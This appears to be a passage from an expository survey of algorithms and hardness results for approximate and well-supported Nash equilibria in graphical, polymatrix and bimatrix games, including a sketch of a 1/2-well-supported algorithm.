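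With m actions, choosing uniformly at random guarantees a slack of only 1 − 1/m. The researchers who proved the two-action threshold conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve 1/2 for any number of actions. Deng and colleagues point out that their own theorem contradicts this conjecture under PPAD-ETH, because a game with a fixed number C of players is also a graphical game in which everyone has C − 1 neighbours.

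Polymatrix games are easier. When each player's total payoff lies between 0 and 1, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a regret of at most slightly above 1/2 for any number of players and actions. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) lowers the guarantee for games with two actions per player from 0.2 to 0.191.

They also show that if we allow about a quarter of the players to have any regret, we can bring the regret of the rest below any fixed ε we choose. This holds when the number of actions is fixed and at most two others affect each player's payoff. By fixing the strategies of that quarter, we can break the cycles of influence so that the remaining players fall into small groups. An exhaustive search can then solve the groups one after another.

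### The best well-supported guarantees

The well-supported version is much harder to achieve in graphical games. Even with two actions per player and payoffs of only 0 or 1, finding a well-supported ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1. Choosing actions by coin toss doesn't work, because it gives positive probability to an action that may be the worst possible.

In two-player games, a slack of 0.31 is too large for the conversion to a well-supported equilibrium to be useful, so researchers developed separate algorithms for finding well-supported equilibria. Jaillet and Farina list the slacks these algorithms guarantee: 2/3 in 2010, then 0.6608, 0.6528 and finally 1/2 + δ, by Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, where δ is arbitrarily small, as in the ordinary guarantees.

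The method in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) first solves two zero-sum games. One gives the column strategy that minimizes the row player's best payoff, and the other gives the row strategy that minimizes the column player's best payoff. If neither player can then earn more than 1/2 from any action, every action is within 1/2 of the best, so the profile is well-supported for ε = 1/2. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps one of these strategies and solves a system of linear inequalities to look for a suitable strategy for the other player.

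If that also fails, part of the game must have an equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of at least 1/2. Every action played in that equilibrium earns at least 1/2, and no action can earn more than 1, so the equilibrium is well-supported for ε = 1/2 in the whole game. The algorithm has not found this equilibrium, but it can search for a profile with small supports that has nearly the same property.

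A sampling argument shows that a fixed support size is enough for this search. Only the sampled actions must still earn nearly 1/2, because no other action can earn more than 1. The union bound therefore covers only the sampled actions, which removes the factor ln m from the number of draws. For δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1,600 draws per player. Searching all such samples takes polynomial time, but the exponent of m is in the thousands.
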